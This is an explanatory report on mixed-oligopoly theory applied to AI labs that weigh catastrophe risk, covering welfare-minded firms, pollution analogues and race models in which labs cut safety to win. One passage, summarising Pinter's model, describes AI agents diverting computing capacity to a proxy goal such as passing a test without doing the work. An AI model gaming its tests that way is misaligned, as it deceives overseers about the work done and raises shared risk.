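# Safety-motivated AI labs in mixed oligopoly: catastrophe risk in place of consumer surplus

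## How a welfare-minded firm changes an ordinary market

An oligopoly is a market with few sellers, each large enough to move the price. In a mixed oligopoly, at least one seller pursues social welfare and the others pursue profit. The welfare-minded seller is usually state-owned, such as a public bank among private banks or a national postal service that competes with private couriers. Much of the theory deals with a government's choice between owning one firm in a badly working market and regulating all of them.

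The artificial intelligence industry has a similar structure. A handful of companies develop the most capable systems, and some of them, including Anthropic and OpenAI, have stated missions that go beyond profit. The main worry behind those missions is that advanced AI could cause a catastrophe, and that a race between developers makes one more likely, rather than that prices will be high and output low. In this report, a safety-motivated lab is an AI developer whose objective gives weight to the chance of catastrophe beyond its own financial loss. The question is which of the theory's predictions still hold when such a lab replaces the state-owned firm, and above all under what conditions the lab slows the industry down or speeds it up.

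The theory of mixed oligopoly does not require state ownership. Poyago-Theotoky, in *Mixed Oligopoly and Public Enterprises* (2024), defines the market by a difference in objectives between firms, and De Donder (2005), in *L'entreprise publique en concurrence*, counts non-profits and employee-owned companies among the firms whose owners want something other than profit. The important factors are the objective of the firm that differs from the others and how its rivals respond.

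### The first models

Merrill and Schneider (1966), in *Government Firms in Oligopoly Industries*, seem to have been the first economists to analyse such a market. According to Coloma (2006), in *Mergers and Acquisitions in Mixed-Oligopoly Markets*, their point was that a government can regulate prices implicitly by setting a pricing rule for one firm that it owns. Harris and Wiens (1980), in *Government Enterprise*, still found virtually no other economic analysis of the problem. *Alternative Strategies of a Public Enterprise in Oligopoly* (De Fraja and Delbono, 1989) introduced the model that became standard.

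In nearly all of this work, the public firm maximises total surplus, which is consumer surplus (what buyers would have been willing to pay, less what they do pay) plus the profits of all firms. According to Delbono's *Efficienza in oligopolio*, Merrill and Schneider are the exception. A dollar that moves from a seller to a buyer leaves total surplus unchanged, and a rival's profit counts for as much as the firm's own.

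The firms in these models compete in quantities, meaning that each decides how much to produce and the price then adjusts to clear the market. De Donder explains the choice. If firms selling an identical product compete in prices instead, the cheapest takes every customer and the price falls to the perfectly competitive level, which leaves no market power to study. Quantity competition also gives the same outcome as a more realistic sequence in which firms first build capacity and then set prices.

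### One firm stops maximising profit

In this example, two firms make the same product. The price is 120 minus their total output, and each firm's cost is half the square of its own output, so a firm's next unit costs about as much as the number of units it already makes. The formulas are De Fraja and Delbono's, but the values of 120 for the market size and 1 for the cost parameter were chosen for this example. It leaves out fixed costs, which would be the same in every case below.

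A firm's best response is the output that serves its objective best, given what its rival produces. For a profit maximiser, one more unit brings in the price, costs the firm its marginal cost, and also lowers the price by 1 on everything else it sells. With output q, the firm therefore stops where the price equals 2q. Written in terms of the rival's output r, this gives

q = (120 − r) / 3.

If both firms behave this way, each produces 30 units. The price is 60, each firm earns a profit of 1,350, consumer surplus is 1,800, and total surplus is 4,500. These outputs are an equilibrium because neither firm can gain by changing its output alone.

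Now let one firm maximise total surplus. At the old equilibrium its next unit would cost 30 to make, and some buyer would pay 60 for it. The profit maximiser left that unit unmade because selling it would have shaved the price on the other 30. To the welfare-minded firm the shaved price is only a transfer from sellers to buyers and drops out of the sum. It goes on producing until the price equals its marginal cost, so its best response is

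q = (120 − r) / 2.

If the rival kept making 30 units, the concerned firm would make 45. But the rival prefers to make 25 when it faces 45 units, and the concerned firm then prefers to make 47.5. These adjustments shrink until each firm's output is its best response to the other's, at 48 for the concerned firm and 24 for its rival. The firms choose at the same moment, so the steps are only a way to find the answer. The price is 48 and total surplus is 4,608.

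Buyers gain 792 from the change, while the concerned firm gives up 198 of profit and its rival loses 486. Society's net gain is a modest 108, and the rival bears most of the cost even though the concerned firm set out to serve everyone's welfare.

The best attainable surplus is 4,800, with both firms making 40 units and a price of 40. Most of the remaining gap of 192 comes from how production is split between the firms. The welfare-minded firm's last unit costs 48 to make, while the rival could have made it for about 24. Splitting the same 72 units evenly would save 144 in costs, three quarters of the gap. Economists call producing the right total allocative efficiency, and producing that total as cheaply as possible productive efficiency. The welfare-minded firm improves allocative efficiency but reduces productive efficiency.

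The assumption that production costs rise with output is important here. If both firms could produce any quantity at the same unit cost, the welfare-minded firm would lower the price to that cost and serve the entire market, and the rival would produce nothing. Poyago-Theotoky calls that outcome unsatisfactory, and modellers avoid it by assuming either rising costs or a public firm that is less efficient than its rivals.

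### How rivals answer

In this example, the rival cuts its output by one unit for every three the concerned firm adds, and it would add one if the concerned firm cut three. Economists call the firms' choices strategic substitutes when rivals respond in the opposite direction like this, and strategic complements when they respond in the same direction. Prices are often strategic complements, because when one shop raises its prices, the shop across the road can more safely raise its own.

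The distinction between substitutes and complements matters more for a firm that wants to do less than for one that wants to do more. Under substitutes, rivals partly offset a cut by expanding. This offset, called displacement below, is one third of the cut here. Under complements, rivals cut too, so the total falls by more than the firm's own cut. A model of output and prices cannot determine whether AI labs' choices are substitutes or complements, because that depends on what the labs are competing over.

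The order in which firms move also changes the answer. De Fraja and Delbono compared four regimes. In the first, the public firm maximises welfare and moves before its rivals, as a Stackelberg leader. In the second, it maximises welfare but all firms move at once. In the third, every firm maximises profit, and in the fourth, the government runs the whole industry. The results for the two-firm example are as follows.

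| Regime | Concerned firm's output | Rival's output | Price | Total surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Both maximise profit | 30 | 30 | 60 | 4,500 |
| One maximises welfare, simultaneous moves | 48 | 24 | 48 | 4,608 |
| One maximises welfare and moves first | 42.9 | 25.7 | 51.4 | 4,629 |
| Government runs both | 40 | 40 | 40 | 4,800 |

When the welfare-minded firm moves first, it increases welfare by limiting its output, because its rival then makes up part of the difference at a lower cost. It therefore stops at about 43 units, even though buyers would pay more for the next unit than it costs to make.

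A firm that moves at the same time as its rival can match the result of moving first if its owners have it put a little weight on profit. In 1998 the economist Toshihiro Matsumura studied a partly privatised firm that maximises a weighted average of total surplus and its own profit. De Donder reports that with two firms, full weight on welfare is never best. A little weight on profit makes the public firm trim its output, which barely lowers total surplus, and the rival's expansion more than makes up for the loss. In the example, the best weight on welfare is 80 percent, which yields the same 42.9 units and surplus of 4,629 as when the firm moves first.

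Harris and Wiens proposed a stronger scheme, in which the public firm announces an output target for the whole industry and promises to produce whatever the private firms don't. Suppose it announces 80 units. The rival can't raise the price by producing less, because the public firm will replace every unit it withholds. The price stays at 40 whatever the rival does, so its most profitable choice is to produce 40 units. Welfare reaches the full 4,800 even though the rival still cares only about profit. The scheme works only if the rival believes the promise and the public firm knows enough about costs to choose the target. Harris and Wiens describe a trial-and-error procedure for finding the target, but admit that private firms that understood the procedure would have reason to distort it by producing too little.

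### When caring about welfare lowers it

De Fraja and Delbono's best-known finding is that, with enough rivals and all firms moving at once, total surplus is higher if the public firm stops maximising welfare and maximises profit like its rivals. They had already called this "rather paradoxical" in *Game-Theoretic Analysis of Welfare Maximizing Oligopolist* (1986), the working paper that preceded the article.

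In the example the reversal comes early. All firms still share the same costs.

| Profit-maximising rivals | Surplus if the concerned firm maximises welfare | Surplus if it maximises profit |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,608 | 4,500 |
| 2 | 5,200 | 5,184 |
| 3 | 5,584 | 5,600 |

With three rivals, a welfare-maximising firm makes 34.3 units and each rival makes 17.1. If it maximised profit instead, each of the four firms would make 20. Buyers gain 473.5 from the firm's concern for welfare, but the rivals together lose 477.6 and the firm itself loses 12.2. De Donder explains that past some number of rivals, the profit they lose exceeds what consumers gain. Competition among many firms has already lowered the price, so the welfare-minded firm has less to correct, and its expansion displaces output from several lower-cost producers instead of one.

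The problem is that the firm treats its rivals' output as fixed when it isn't. If it moves first against the same three rivals, it makes only 26.3 units and total surplus is 5,625, which is higher than either figure in the last row of the table. Delbono states the general result that a welfare-maximising leader always does better than a purely private oligopoly when all firms share the same technology and marginal costs rise. So the paradox shows only that a firm with good aims can do harm in a crowded market when it cannot commit in advance and its rivals adjust, not that concern for welfare is useless there.

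### Catastrophe in place of consumer surplus

Matsumura's weighted objective is a convenient template for a safety-motivated lab, because it already combines a firm's own profit with something else the firm cares about. Keep the profit, take out total surplus, and put in the expected loss from a catastrophe:

**lab's objective = own profit − L × P**

Here P is the probability of a catastrophe and L is the loss the lab attaches to one. The formula is an adaptation that does not appear in the mixed-oligopoly works discussed above, and their results do not automatically carry over to it. A profit-maximising lab fits the same formula with a small L, since a catastrophe would also cost it money. The safety-motivated lab has a larger L because it also counts harm to other people.

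The lab's first reaction follows the same formal reasoning as the public firm's. At 30 units, the profit maximiser's next unit added nothing to its profit but did add to total surplus, so a firm that counted total surplus kept producing. A profit-maximising lab would speed up development until a little more speed added nothing to profit. If that extra speed also raises P, a lab with a larger L stops sooner. Both the public firm and the safety-motivated lab take account of an effect that a profit maximiser in their place would ignore, which leads the public firm to expand and the lab to hold back.

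This reaction assumes that rivals' behavior is fixed and that the lab's own speed raises P. A lab might instead believe that its speed lowers P, for instance because it expects to handle a powerful system more carefully than whoever would otherwise build it first. The same formula, with the same large L, then implies that the lab should go faster.

A firm in the market model sets only its output, but a lab also chooses at least two things, how fast to develop and how much to spend on making what it develops safe. Restraint here means developing more slowly or more safely than a profit-maximising lab in the same position would, and rivals may respond differently to the two. A lab that slows down may lose customers and researchers to rivals, while one that keeps its pace and pays for more testing gives up money but may keep its place in the race.

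Harm to rivals also works differently. The public firm hurt its competitor only through the price, and buyers gained most of what the competitor lost. A catastrophe harms the lab that caused it, the other labs, and people who bought nothing from any of them, with no matching gain to anyone. Since P depends on what every lab does, a careful lab can suffer from a careless one's choices, and the careless lab benefits from the careful one's precautions without contributing to them. Even a rival indifferent to welfare has some stake in P through its own losses, whereas the private firm in the market example had no comparable reason to share its competitor's aims.

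What has disappeared from the formula is the buyer. Total surplus contained everything users gain beyond what they pay, and that was the very term that made the public firm expand. A lab that maximises profit minus expected catastrophe gives no weight to a patient who would have benefited from a drug discovered a year earlier, except insofar as somebody pays the lab for it. One can put the term back:

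**lab's objective = own profit + users' surplus − L × P**

The lab now has one reason to go faster than a profit maximiser would and one reason to go slower. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a month's extra speed is worth $1 billion to users beyond what they pay, and raises the probability of catastrophe by one in ten thousand. The two effects cancel when L, the loss from a catastrophe, is $10 trillion. The lab goes slower than a profit maximiser if L is larger and faster if L is smaller, even though it counts the danger in full.

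Leaving users out also means that the lab's objective differs from social welfare. In the classic models, as Coloma points out, the public firm's objective is the same standard the economist uses to judge the outcome. A lab whose objective omits users could reduce the danger and still leave people worse off overall, if the harm to users from the delay outweighed the benefit of the added safety.

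## A polluting market: one firm counts the damage and its rivals do not

No published model described as a mixed oligopoly seems to include one AI lab that weighs catastrophe risk while competing with labs that maximise profit. Poyago-Theotoky's survey covers applications of the theory to hospitals, schools, universities, postal services and transport, but not to AI. The closest case economists have studied in detail is a polluting industry in which one firm's objective includes a harm that its rivals ignore, and the rivals can respond to what that firm does.

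### A public firm that cleans up

Cato (2008), in *Privatization and the Environment*, added pollution to the standard model. One public firm competes in quantities with several private firms, all with the same technology. Each firm chooses its output and its emissions. Emitting less raises both the total cost of production and the cost of each additional unit. Above a certain level, further emissions save no money, so no firm exceeds it.

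The public firm maximises

**welfare = consumer surplus + all firms' profits − damage from total emissions**

and a parameter, γ, sets how harmful the emissions are. The private firms' profits contain no damage term, so they always emit the maximum. Both kinds of firm choose output by the same rules as in the market without pollution, so the public firm still expands until the price equals its marginal cost. It also cuts emissions until avoiding one more tonne would cost as much as the damage from that tonne.

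Damage affects the public firm's output only through this choice of emissions. Cato's first proposition is that as γ rises, the public firm's emissions and output both fall, each private firm's output rises, and total output falls. The public firm produces less because cutting emissions raises its marginal cost. The private firms then produce more because their best responses slope downward, but their combined increase is smaller than the public firm's cut.

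Suppose that, in the earlier two-firm example, cleaning up raises the welfare-minded firm's marginal cost by a quarter. Its output falls from 48 units to 41.7, the rival's rises from 24 to 26.1, and total output falls from 72 to 67.8.

Cato's second proposition concerns De Fraja and Delbono's paradox, in which a welfare-maximising firm does more harm than good in a crowded market. Cato starts from such a market, with no pollution damage, and lets γ rise. Welfare falls whether the public firm keeps its objective or switches to profit, but it falls faster after a switch. One reason is that a profit-maximising firm emits more. The other is that a public firm that counts the damage shifts output towards private firms as γ rises, which is a gain in itself. The private firms were producing too little, so their extra units are worth more to buyers than they cost to make, while the public firm's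 last unit was worth only what it cost. Switching to profit therefore raises welfare when γ is below a threshold and lowers it when γ is above. Cato advises governments not to privatise firms in very dirty industries.

The second reason depends on the model's assumption that a private firm emits the same maximum amount however much it produces. When a private firm takes over some of the public firm's output, it therefore adds no pollution, and the industry's emissions fall by exactly as much as the public firm's do. This assumption would be optimistic for AI, because if a lab slows down and a rival speeds up in response, the rival's extra speed presumably adds some danger.

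### Damage on every unit

A harsher version of the example drops this assumption. The price is again 120 minus total output, and each firm's cost is half the square of its own output. Now every unit, whichever firm makes it, also does damage d to outsiders, and firms can reduce the damage only by producing less. The results below come from solving this example and are not Cato's.

The rival ignores d, so its best response is still (120 − q) / 3. The concerned firm's best response depends on whether it subtracts the damage from its own profit or from total surplus. *Strategic vs. altruistic Corporate Social Responsibility* (Borsenberger, Cremer and colleagues, 2025) studies both cases in a duopoly with a strategic rival, which cares about emissions only as far as its customers do. The "environmentally committed" firm maximises its own profit minus a share of the damage, while the "fully committed"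 firm maximises total surplus minus the damage and in effect charges itself a tax for the harm its customers overlook.

In the example, a firm that maximises total surplus minus damage makes

q = 48 − 0.6d,

and its rival makes 24 + 0.2d. A firm that maximises its own profit minus the full damage makes

q = 30 − 0.375d,

and its rival makes 30 + 0.125d. When both firms maximise profit they make 60 units between them, whatever d is.

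| Damage per unit | Concerned firm maximises | Its output | Rival's output | Total output | Total surplus less damage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 24 | Profit only | 30 | 30 | 60 | 3,060 |
| 24 | Total surplus − damage | 33.6 | 28.8 | 62.4 | 3,064 |
| 24 | Own profit − damage | 21 | 33 | 54 | 2,961 |
| 60 | Profit only | 30 | 30 | 60 | 900 |
| 60 | Total surplus − damage | 12 | 36 | 48 | 1,008 |
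| 60 | Own profit − damage | 7.5 | 37.5 | 45 | 956 |

The firm that counts total surplus raises industry output when d is below 30 and lowers it when d is above 30. Two profit-maximising firms hold output down to keep the price up, but they also push it up by ignoring the damage. At d = 30 these two errors cancel exactly, and their total of 60 units is the right one. At d = 24 the right total is 64, so the firm that counts total surplus is right to produce more than a profit maximiser would, even though it counts all the damage and causes more of it.

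The firm that subtracts damage from its own profit has no reason to expand, and it holds back output at every positive d. This makes it look like the more responsible of the two. At d = 24, its restraint reduces damage by 144, but buyers lose 342 and the firm gives up 184.5, while its rival gains 283.5. Overall, society is 99 worse off. In this market, that kind of restraint lowers welfare until d reaches about 53 and raises it above that level.

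A safety-motivated lab could resemble either firm, depending on whether it counts users' gains. Two labs with the same estimate of the risk could therefore have opposite effects on the market.

A threshold like Cato's still exists in this version, but it lies beyond the point where the concerned firm has left the market. With three rivals, a firm that switches from maximizing profit to maximizing total surplus minus damage lowers welfare at every d below 52 except d = 20, where both objectives lead to the same output. The firm has already stopped producing by the time d reaches 48. When rivals' extra output pollutes as much as the output it replaces, being conscientious in a crowded market is much less useful than Cato's result suggests.

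### When restraint raises the damage

In the two-firm example, the rival produces an extra third of a unit for every unit the concerned firm cuts. If both firms' units are equally harmful, cutting one unit prevents only two thirds of the damage a unit causes. The concerned firm treats the rival's output as fixed, so it overestimates the damage it prevents by 50%.

Now let the firms differ. Call the damage from one of the concerned firm's units h, and the damage from one of the rival's units k. When the concerned firm cuts one unit, total damage changes by

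−h + k/3.

Restraint increases total damage only if k is more than 3h, meaning that the rival's unit is more than three times as harmful as the unit it partly replaces. Below that ratio, the rival's extra output offsets only part of the damage that restraint prevents.

A firm that foresaw the response would count only h − k/3 as the damage from its own next unit. If k were above 3h, that number would be negative, and concern about damage would become a reason to produce more. A lab makes this kind of argument when it says it must stay at the frontier because its competitors are more reckless. The argument depends on both how much more dangerous the competitor is and how much of the lab's work the competitor would take over, so a high value for one isn't enough.

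The factor of three is specific to this example, and it falls with each extra rival because more firms respond to the same cut. Three rivals together replace three fifths of each unit the firm cuts, so restraint backfires if their units are more than 1.67 times as harmful as the firm's own. With ten rivals, the threshold is 1.2.

In *Incomplete Environmental Regulation, Imperfect Competition, and Emissions Leakage*, Fowlie (2007) derived a similar test for rules that cover only some of an industry's firms. A regulated firm that pays for each tonne it emits behaves much like a firm that charges itself for the damage. Fowlie assumes constant unit costs, so a rival can expand more cheaply than in the example above. With two firms, the rival replaces half of any cut in the regulated firm's output, and her equations imply that total emissions rise if the exempt firm is more than twice as dirty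 as the regulated one.

She also simulated a cap on greenhouse gases from the power plants that supply California. If the cap exempted producers outside the state, their extra emissions would offset 62 to 65 percent of the regulated producers' cuts. Total emissions would still fall by about 3 percent, compared with 9 to 10 percent if the cap covered all producers, but each tonne avoided would cost almost three times as much as under the full cap.

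The analysis so far takes the number of firms as given. Suppose instead that any private firm can enter the example market by paying a fixed cost of 864, which is exactly what the single rival earned when d was zero and the other firm maximised total surplus. If d rises to 24, the concerned firm cuts its output from 48 units to 24, and a second rival enters and produces the other 24. If d rises to 48, the concerned firm closes and a third rival takes its place, so total output is 72 units at all three values of d.

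Cato proves in general that with free entry, neither total output nor the output of each private firm depends on how harmful the pollution is, because firms keep entering until the price returns to the level where a private firm just breaks even. Output shifts from the public firm to new entrants, and existing private firms no longer expand, so the welfare gain from their expansion disappears. The public firm's own clean-up still has some benefit in Cato's model, but each entrant adds a full load of emissions. In the harsher example, where every unit of output pollutes, the public firm's restraint leaves total pollution unchanged if entrants are equally dirty and raises it if they are even slightly dirtier.

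Entering frontier AI is expensive, so complete replacement is best read as a limiting case. The direction of the response is also less certain than it appears in these models, because they all assume quantity competition. In *Endogenous choice of environmental corporate social responsibility in a mixed duopoly* (Xu, Zhao and Lee, 2025), the owners of a public and a private firm decide whether to give their managers environmental incentives. Only the public firm adopts them under quantity competition, but both firms do under price competition.

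### When the regulator responds as well

Governments also react to a careful firm, and their reaction can undo its work. Pal and Saha (2015), in *Pollution Tax, Partial Privatization and Environment*, studied a public firm and a private one that make similar but not identical products. The government first decides what share of the public firm to sell to private investors and how heavily to tax pollution. Each firm then chooses its output and how much of its pollution to clean up.

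Pal and Saha solved the model both for a public firm that shares the government's concern for the environment and for one that doesn't. They had evidence for both cases. Studies of China found that state-owned firms invested more in reducing pollution than private ones did, while state-owned pulp and paper plants in Bangladesh, India, Indonesia and Thailand polluted far more than private plants.

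When the public firm is unconcerned about environmental damage, damage first rises and then falls as the government sells more of the firm. Selling shares reduces total output, which helps the environment, but it also leads the government to lower the tax, which encourages both firms to produce more and clean up less. Damage peaks at the level of private ownership that is best for welfare.

With a concerned public firm, the algebra is too complicated to give a general answer, so Pal and Saha used numerical examples. In these examples, the best partial sale leaves damage lower than before any sale. But in all nine cases that they calculated for both kinds of public firm, damage was higher with the concerned firm when each kind was under the policy that suits it best.

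One of those cases, with moderately similar products, shows how it happens. (Emissions here are output minus clean-up.)

| | Unconcerned public firm | Concerned public firm |
|---|---|---|
| Pollution tax | 1.84 | 1.43 |
| Public firm's emissions | 3.95 | 3.41 |
| Private firm's emissions | 0.79 | 1.42 |
| Total damage | 5.61 | 5.82 |
| Welfare | 47.4 | 47.6 |

The concerned firm produces slightly less and cleans up more. The government can then set a lower tax. The private firm responds only to the tax, so it produces more, cleans up less and nearly doubles its emissions. Welfare rises a little because people get more of the product, but anyone who had supported the concerned firm to reduce pollution would be disappointed.

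A simpler version of the model has no clean-up, and the two firms' products are identical and do the same damage per unit. A concerned public firm then cuts its output by twice the damage per unit, the private firm makes up half of the cut, and the government needs no tax. If the public firm is unconcerned, a tax equal to the damage per unit gives the same total output, damage and welfare. In this version, the public firm's concern and the tax are perfect substitutes, so the concern is useful only if the government can't impose the tax.

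For AI policy, the worry would be that a government eases its rules for every developer because the most visible one seems careful. In Pal and Saha's model, the government relaxes the tax knowing how both firms will respond, and welfare rises as a result. A government that misjudged the careless developer would get no such gain from easing its rules.

### Keeping both output and the common loss

The example suggests that a concerned lab should weigh what people gain from AI as well as the danger. *AI Misalignment and the Limits of Market Discipline* (Pinter, 2026) provides an objective that weighs both for a whole economy. In the model, firms hand computing capacity to AI agents that pursue partly the firm's profit and partly a proxy, such as passing a test without doing the work the test was meant to check. When agents divert capacity to the proxy, they raise the chance of a common loss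 that destroys part of everyone's output.

Pinter measures welfare as

**welfare = log(consumption now) + β × [log(output later) + P × log(s)]**

where β is the weight on the future, P is the chance of the common loss, and s is the share of output that survives it. Installing AI capacity uses up consumption now and changes both output and P later. Because s is less than one, its logarithm is negative, and the last term is a penalty for risk. If half of output would survive, one more percentage point of risk is as bad as losing about 0.7 percent of later output. If only a hundredth would survive, it is as bad as losing 4.6 percent. The penalty grows without limit as s approaches zero, so the formula suits a severe economic disaster better than human extinction.

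Investors in this economy take their exposure to the loss into account but treat its probability as given. In the one-sector version, they therefore install too much AI capacity, and a small coordinated cut raises welfare, provided the feedback from risk to further diversion is not too strong. In Pinter's numerical illustration, the best level of capacity is about 14 percent below the market level. Cutting further lowers welfare because the additional lost production outweighs the added safety.

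With two sectors, the advice can reverse. Suppose one sector makes devices and the other makes software for them. More AI capacity in the device sector makes software scarcer and more valuable, which can draw the software sector's AI agents back to useful work. Total diversion and the risk of a common loss may then both fall. Pinter gives an example where people would be better off with more capacity in one of the sectors.

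None of this supports restraint by a single lab. In Pinter's model, each firm is so small that its cut alone would change neither prices nor the risk, and the welfare gain comes from all the firms cutting together.

### Where a catastrophe differs from pollution

Pollution adds up across firms. In the example, a unit does the same damage whichever firm makes it, so any firm can reduce the total by making less. A catastrophe may instead come from whichever lab is furthest ahead. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) models the risk as a function of the more capable firm's technology. In that case, a lagging lab doesn't directly change the risk by slowing down, and a leading lab that holds back reduces the risk only while no rival overtakes it. The displacement test assumed that every unit adds to the damage, so it can't be applied to this case without changes.

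Even where every lab's danger does count, probabilities don't add up the way tonnes do. If several labs could each independently cause a catastrophe, making one lab safe matters only if no other lab would have caused one anyway. When the others have a 10 percent chance of causing a catastrophe, a lab's precautions are worth 90 percent of what they would be worth if it were alone, and that falls to 25 percent when the others' chance is 75 percent. Pollution models usually assume the opposite. In Cato's model and in Pal and Saha's, each additional tonne does more damage than the one before, so a clean firm is most valuable when its rivals pollute heavily.

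Pollution also does not reduce the polluters' own profits. The damage d did not enter the rival's best response, which was the same at d = 60 as at d = 0. A catastrophe, by contrast, could end every lab's profits, so even a purely commercial rival has a reason to hold back. That reason is weaker than it should be because each lab bears only part of the danger that its own speed adds, as Gan (2026) points out in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI*.

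The rivals in a polluting market are not trying to finish first, either. When one firm cuts back, a rival that expands gains a few more customers at a slightly higher price, and each further unit is worth less to it than the last. A lab that speeds up may win a lead worth far more than the extra sales along the way, which gives it a motive for risk-taking that is absent from these pollution models.

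## A race in which labs cut safety to win

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; published in *AI & Society* in 2016) presents a small model of labs' motive to cut safety to win, which several later papers extend. In the model, labs compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each has a capability c, a random number between 0 and m, and chooses a safety level s between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). The lab with the highest score, c − s, wins. Its system works safely with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster.

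Dropping every precaution adds 1 to a lab's score, so m measures how much capability matters compared with taking fewer precautions. When m is 10, dropping every precaution adds only a tenth as much as moving from the lowest possible capability to the highest. When m is 0.1, a lab with no precautions beats a fully safe one, however capable the safe one is.

A lab's own success is worth 1 to it, and a disaster is worth 0. The lab's enmity, e, is how much worse it rates a rival's safe success than its own, from 0 (indifferent to which lab succeeds) to 1 (as bad as disaster), so a rival's safe success is worth 1 − e to it. A firm that earns nothing unless it comes first, and loses nothing further in a disaster, has an enmity of 1 even if it feels no hostility towards its rivals.

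### Racing blind

In the first version of the model, no lab knows its own capability or any other lab's. Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the situation in AI research in 2013, because people knew what resources they had but not how hard the problem was. Because no information distinguishes the labs, all n choose the same safety level, and each wins with probability 1/n.

Suppose one lab lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/m. Winning instead of losing is worth s − (1 − e)s, or es, so the expected gain is esε/m. The cost arises in the 1/n of cases where the lab would have won anyway, because disaster is now more likely by ε. That is an expected loss of ε/n. The lab has no reason to move when the gain equals the loss, which gives

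s = m / (en),

or complete safety if the formula gives more than 1. With m = 1 and two labs, safety is 0.5 when enmity is 1, so the race ends in disaster half the time. When enmity is 0.5, safety is complete. More labs also mean less safety, since n is in the denominator.

The paper assumes every lab has the same enmity. The middle row below, for a mixed pair, comes from solving the same equations with m = 1 and a different enmity for each lab, so it is not a result from the paper.

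| Enmity of lab A and lab B | Safety of A and B | A's chance of winning | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 and 1 | 0.50 and 0.50 | 50% | 50% |
| 0.5 and 1 | 0.78 and 0.68 | 40% | 28% |
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 1 and 1 | 50% | 0% |

Lab B becomes safer in the second row even though its aims are the same as in the first. Lab A has fallen behind, so B will probably win anyway, and any extra risk B takes is more likely to spoil a win it would already have had. There are also fewer close races that B could win by cutting safety. Safety levels are therefore strategic complements in this model. Near the starting point, B adds about 0.6 units of safety for each unit A adds, whereas the rival in the market example offset a third of the concerned firm's cut.

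When safety choices are complements, a less careful rival can also lead a careful lab to cut its own safety. Lab A chooses complete safety against a rival like itself but only 0.78 against a rival with an enmity of 1. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, found the same pattern among states. They assume that democracies mind a disaster more than autocracies do, and find that a democracy takes fewer precautions when racing an autocracy than when racing another democracy.

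### When the labs can see each other

Now let every lab know every capability. Call the leader's advantage over the next lab Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake it by choosing a safety level just below s − Δ, and would then succeed with about that probability. If it stays behind, it gets (1 − e)s. It is indifferent when

s − Δ = (1 − e)s, which gives s = Δ / e.

The leader's safety equals its lead divided by enmity, again with a maximum of 1, because any more safety would tempt the follower to overtake it.

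Armstrong and colleagues give every lab the same enmity, e, but the e in this condition comes from the follower's payoffs. If the labs differ, the condition therefore depends on the follower's enmity. (The asymmetric case is derived here from their equations.) With a lead of 0.2, a follower with an enmity of 1 pushes the leader's safety level down to 0.2, an 80 percent chance of disaster, while a follower with an enmity of 0.4 pushes it down only to 0.5.

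The leader's own enmity does not affect its safety level. If a careful lab with an enmity of 0.4 is 0.2 ahead of a rival with an enmity of 1, its safety level is 0.2, the same as any other leader's in its place, because a little more caution would hand the race to a rival that takes no precautions. If the careful lab is 0.2 behind, the rival can choose a safety level of 0.5 without losing the race. In this version of the race, the careful lab's values reduce the danger only when it is in second place.

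A lab's position in the race matters as well as its values, so helping a careful follower can backfire. If extra computing power let the follower halve the lead from 0.2 to 0.1, the leader would cut its safety from 0.5 to 0.25. *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI* (Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager, 2023) studies such help in a different race model, where labs buy computing power and divide it between performance and safety. It calls a lab safety-conscious if the lab believes that safety is expensive to achieve. In the paper's simulations, subsidising a lab that is much more safety-conscious than its competitors usually makes disaster less likely, but subsidising one that is only somewhat more safety-conscious often makes disaster more likely.

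Knowledge of capabilities can be dangerous. The risks below follow from Armstrong and colleagues' formulas for two labs and m = 1, averaged over all the capabilities the labs might have.

| What the labs know | Risk at enmity 1 | Risk at enmity 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | 50% | 0% |
| Only their own | 67% | 56% |
| Everyone's | 67% | 42% |

A lab that learns it is weak cuts corners to catch up, and labs that learn they are close cut corners to beat each other. Armstrong and colleagues conclude that ignorance is always safest. Whether open information is more dangerous than private information depends on enmity and m, and Emery-Xu and colleagues show that it also depends on luck. In their model, a higher score improves a lab's odds of winning but doesn't guarantee a win. When luck plays a large part, open information is safer than private information, because labs that know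 they are far apart stop competing and even close rivals gain little from cutting corners.

When luck affects who wins, the leader's values also matter, because it can accept a lower chance of winning in return for more safety. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) describe an outcome of this kind, called Subversion, in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* Two states each choose either to race, with a 15 percent risk of catastrophe if they win, or to "pause", which removes that risk but slows them down. Suppose the front-runner would win 88 percent of the time if both made the same choice, and the loser gets nothing. At the lowest level of uncertainty they plot, their formulas imply that the front-runner pauses and the laggard races whenever catastrophe is between about 1.4 and 3.6 times as bad as winning is good. The front-runner's chance of winning then drops to 62 percent, but the risk of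 catastrophe is about 6 percent, compared with 15 percent if both raced.

### The enmity of a safety-motivated lab

The objective introduced earlier, a lab's own profit minus L × P, translates directly into an enmity. Let the prize be the extra commercial value that goes to the winner, V what the lab would earn if a rival won, and L the loss it attaches to a catastrophe. Rescaling these payoffs so that the lab's own success is worth 1 and disaster 0 gives

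e = prize / (prize + V + L).

Suppose the prize is $100 billion and losing earns nothing. A lab that counts catastrophe as no loss has an enmity of 1. If it counts catastrophe as a $150 billion loss, its enmity is 0.4, the figure used for the careful lab above, and at $900 billion it is 0.1. A lab that cares about disaster and not about who wins therefore has low enmity. A higher V also lowers enmity, so a purely commercial lab that expects to do well in second place also has little reason to cut corners.

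Roussel and colleagues say they depart from the 2013 model by allowing a catastrophe to do more harm than winning does good. By the formula above, when the loser gets nothing, this happens if enmity is below one half, so the 2013 model already included the case.

Low enmity also requires the lab to think that a rival's success would be reasonably good. Suppose the last lab, with its L of $900 billion, believes there is a 30 percent chance that a rival's apparently safe success would turn out as badly as a catastrophe, perhaps because the rival would misuse the system. Its enmity rises from 0.1 to 0.37. A larger L cannot bring it below 0.3, because the harm the lab expects from a rival's victory grows in proportion to L. Concern about catastrophe therefore lowers enmity only to the extent that the lab trusts the winner, and a lab that distrusts its rivals' safety may race hard for that reason.

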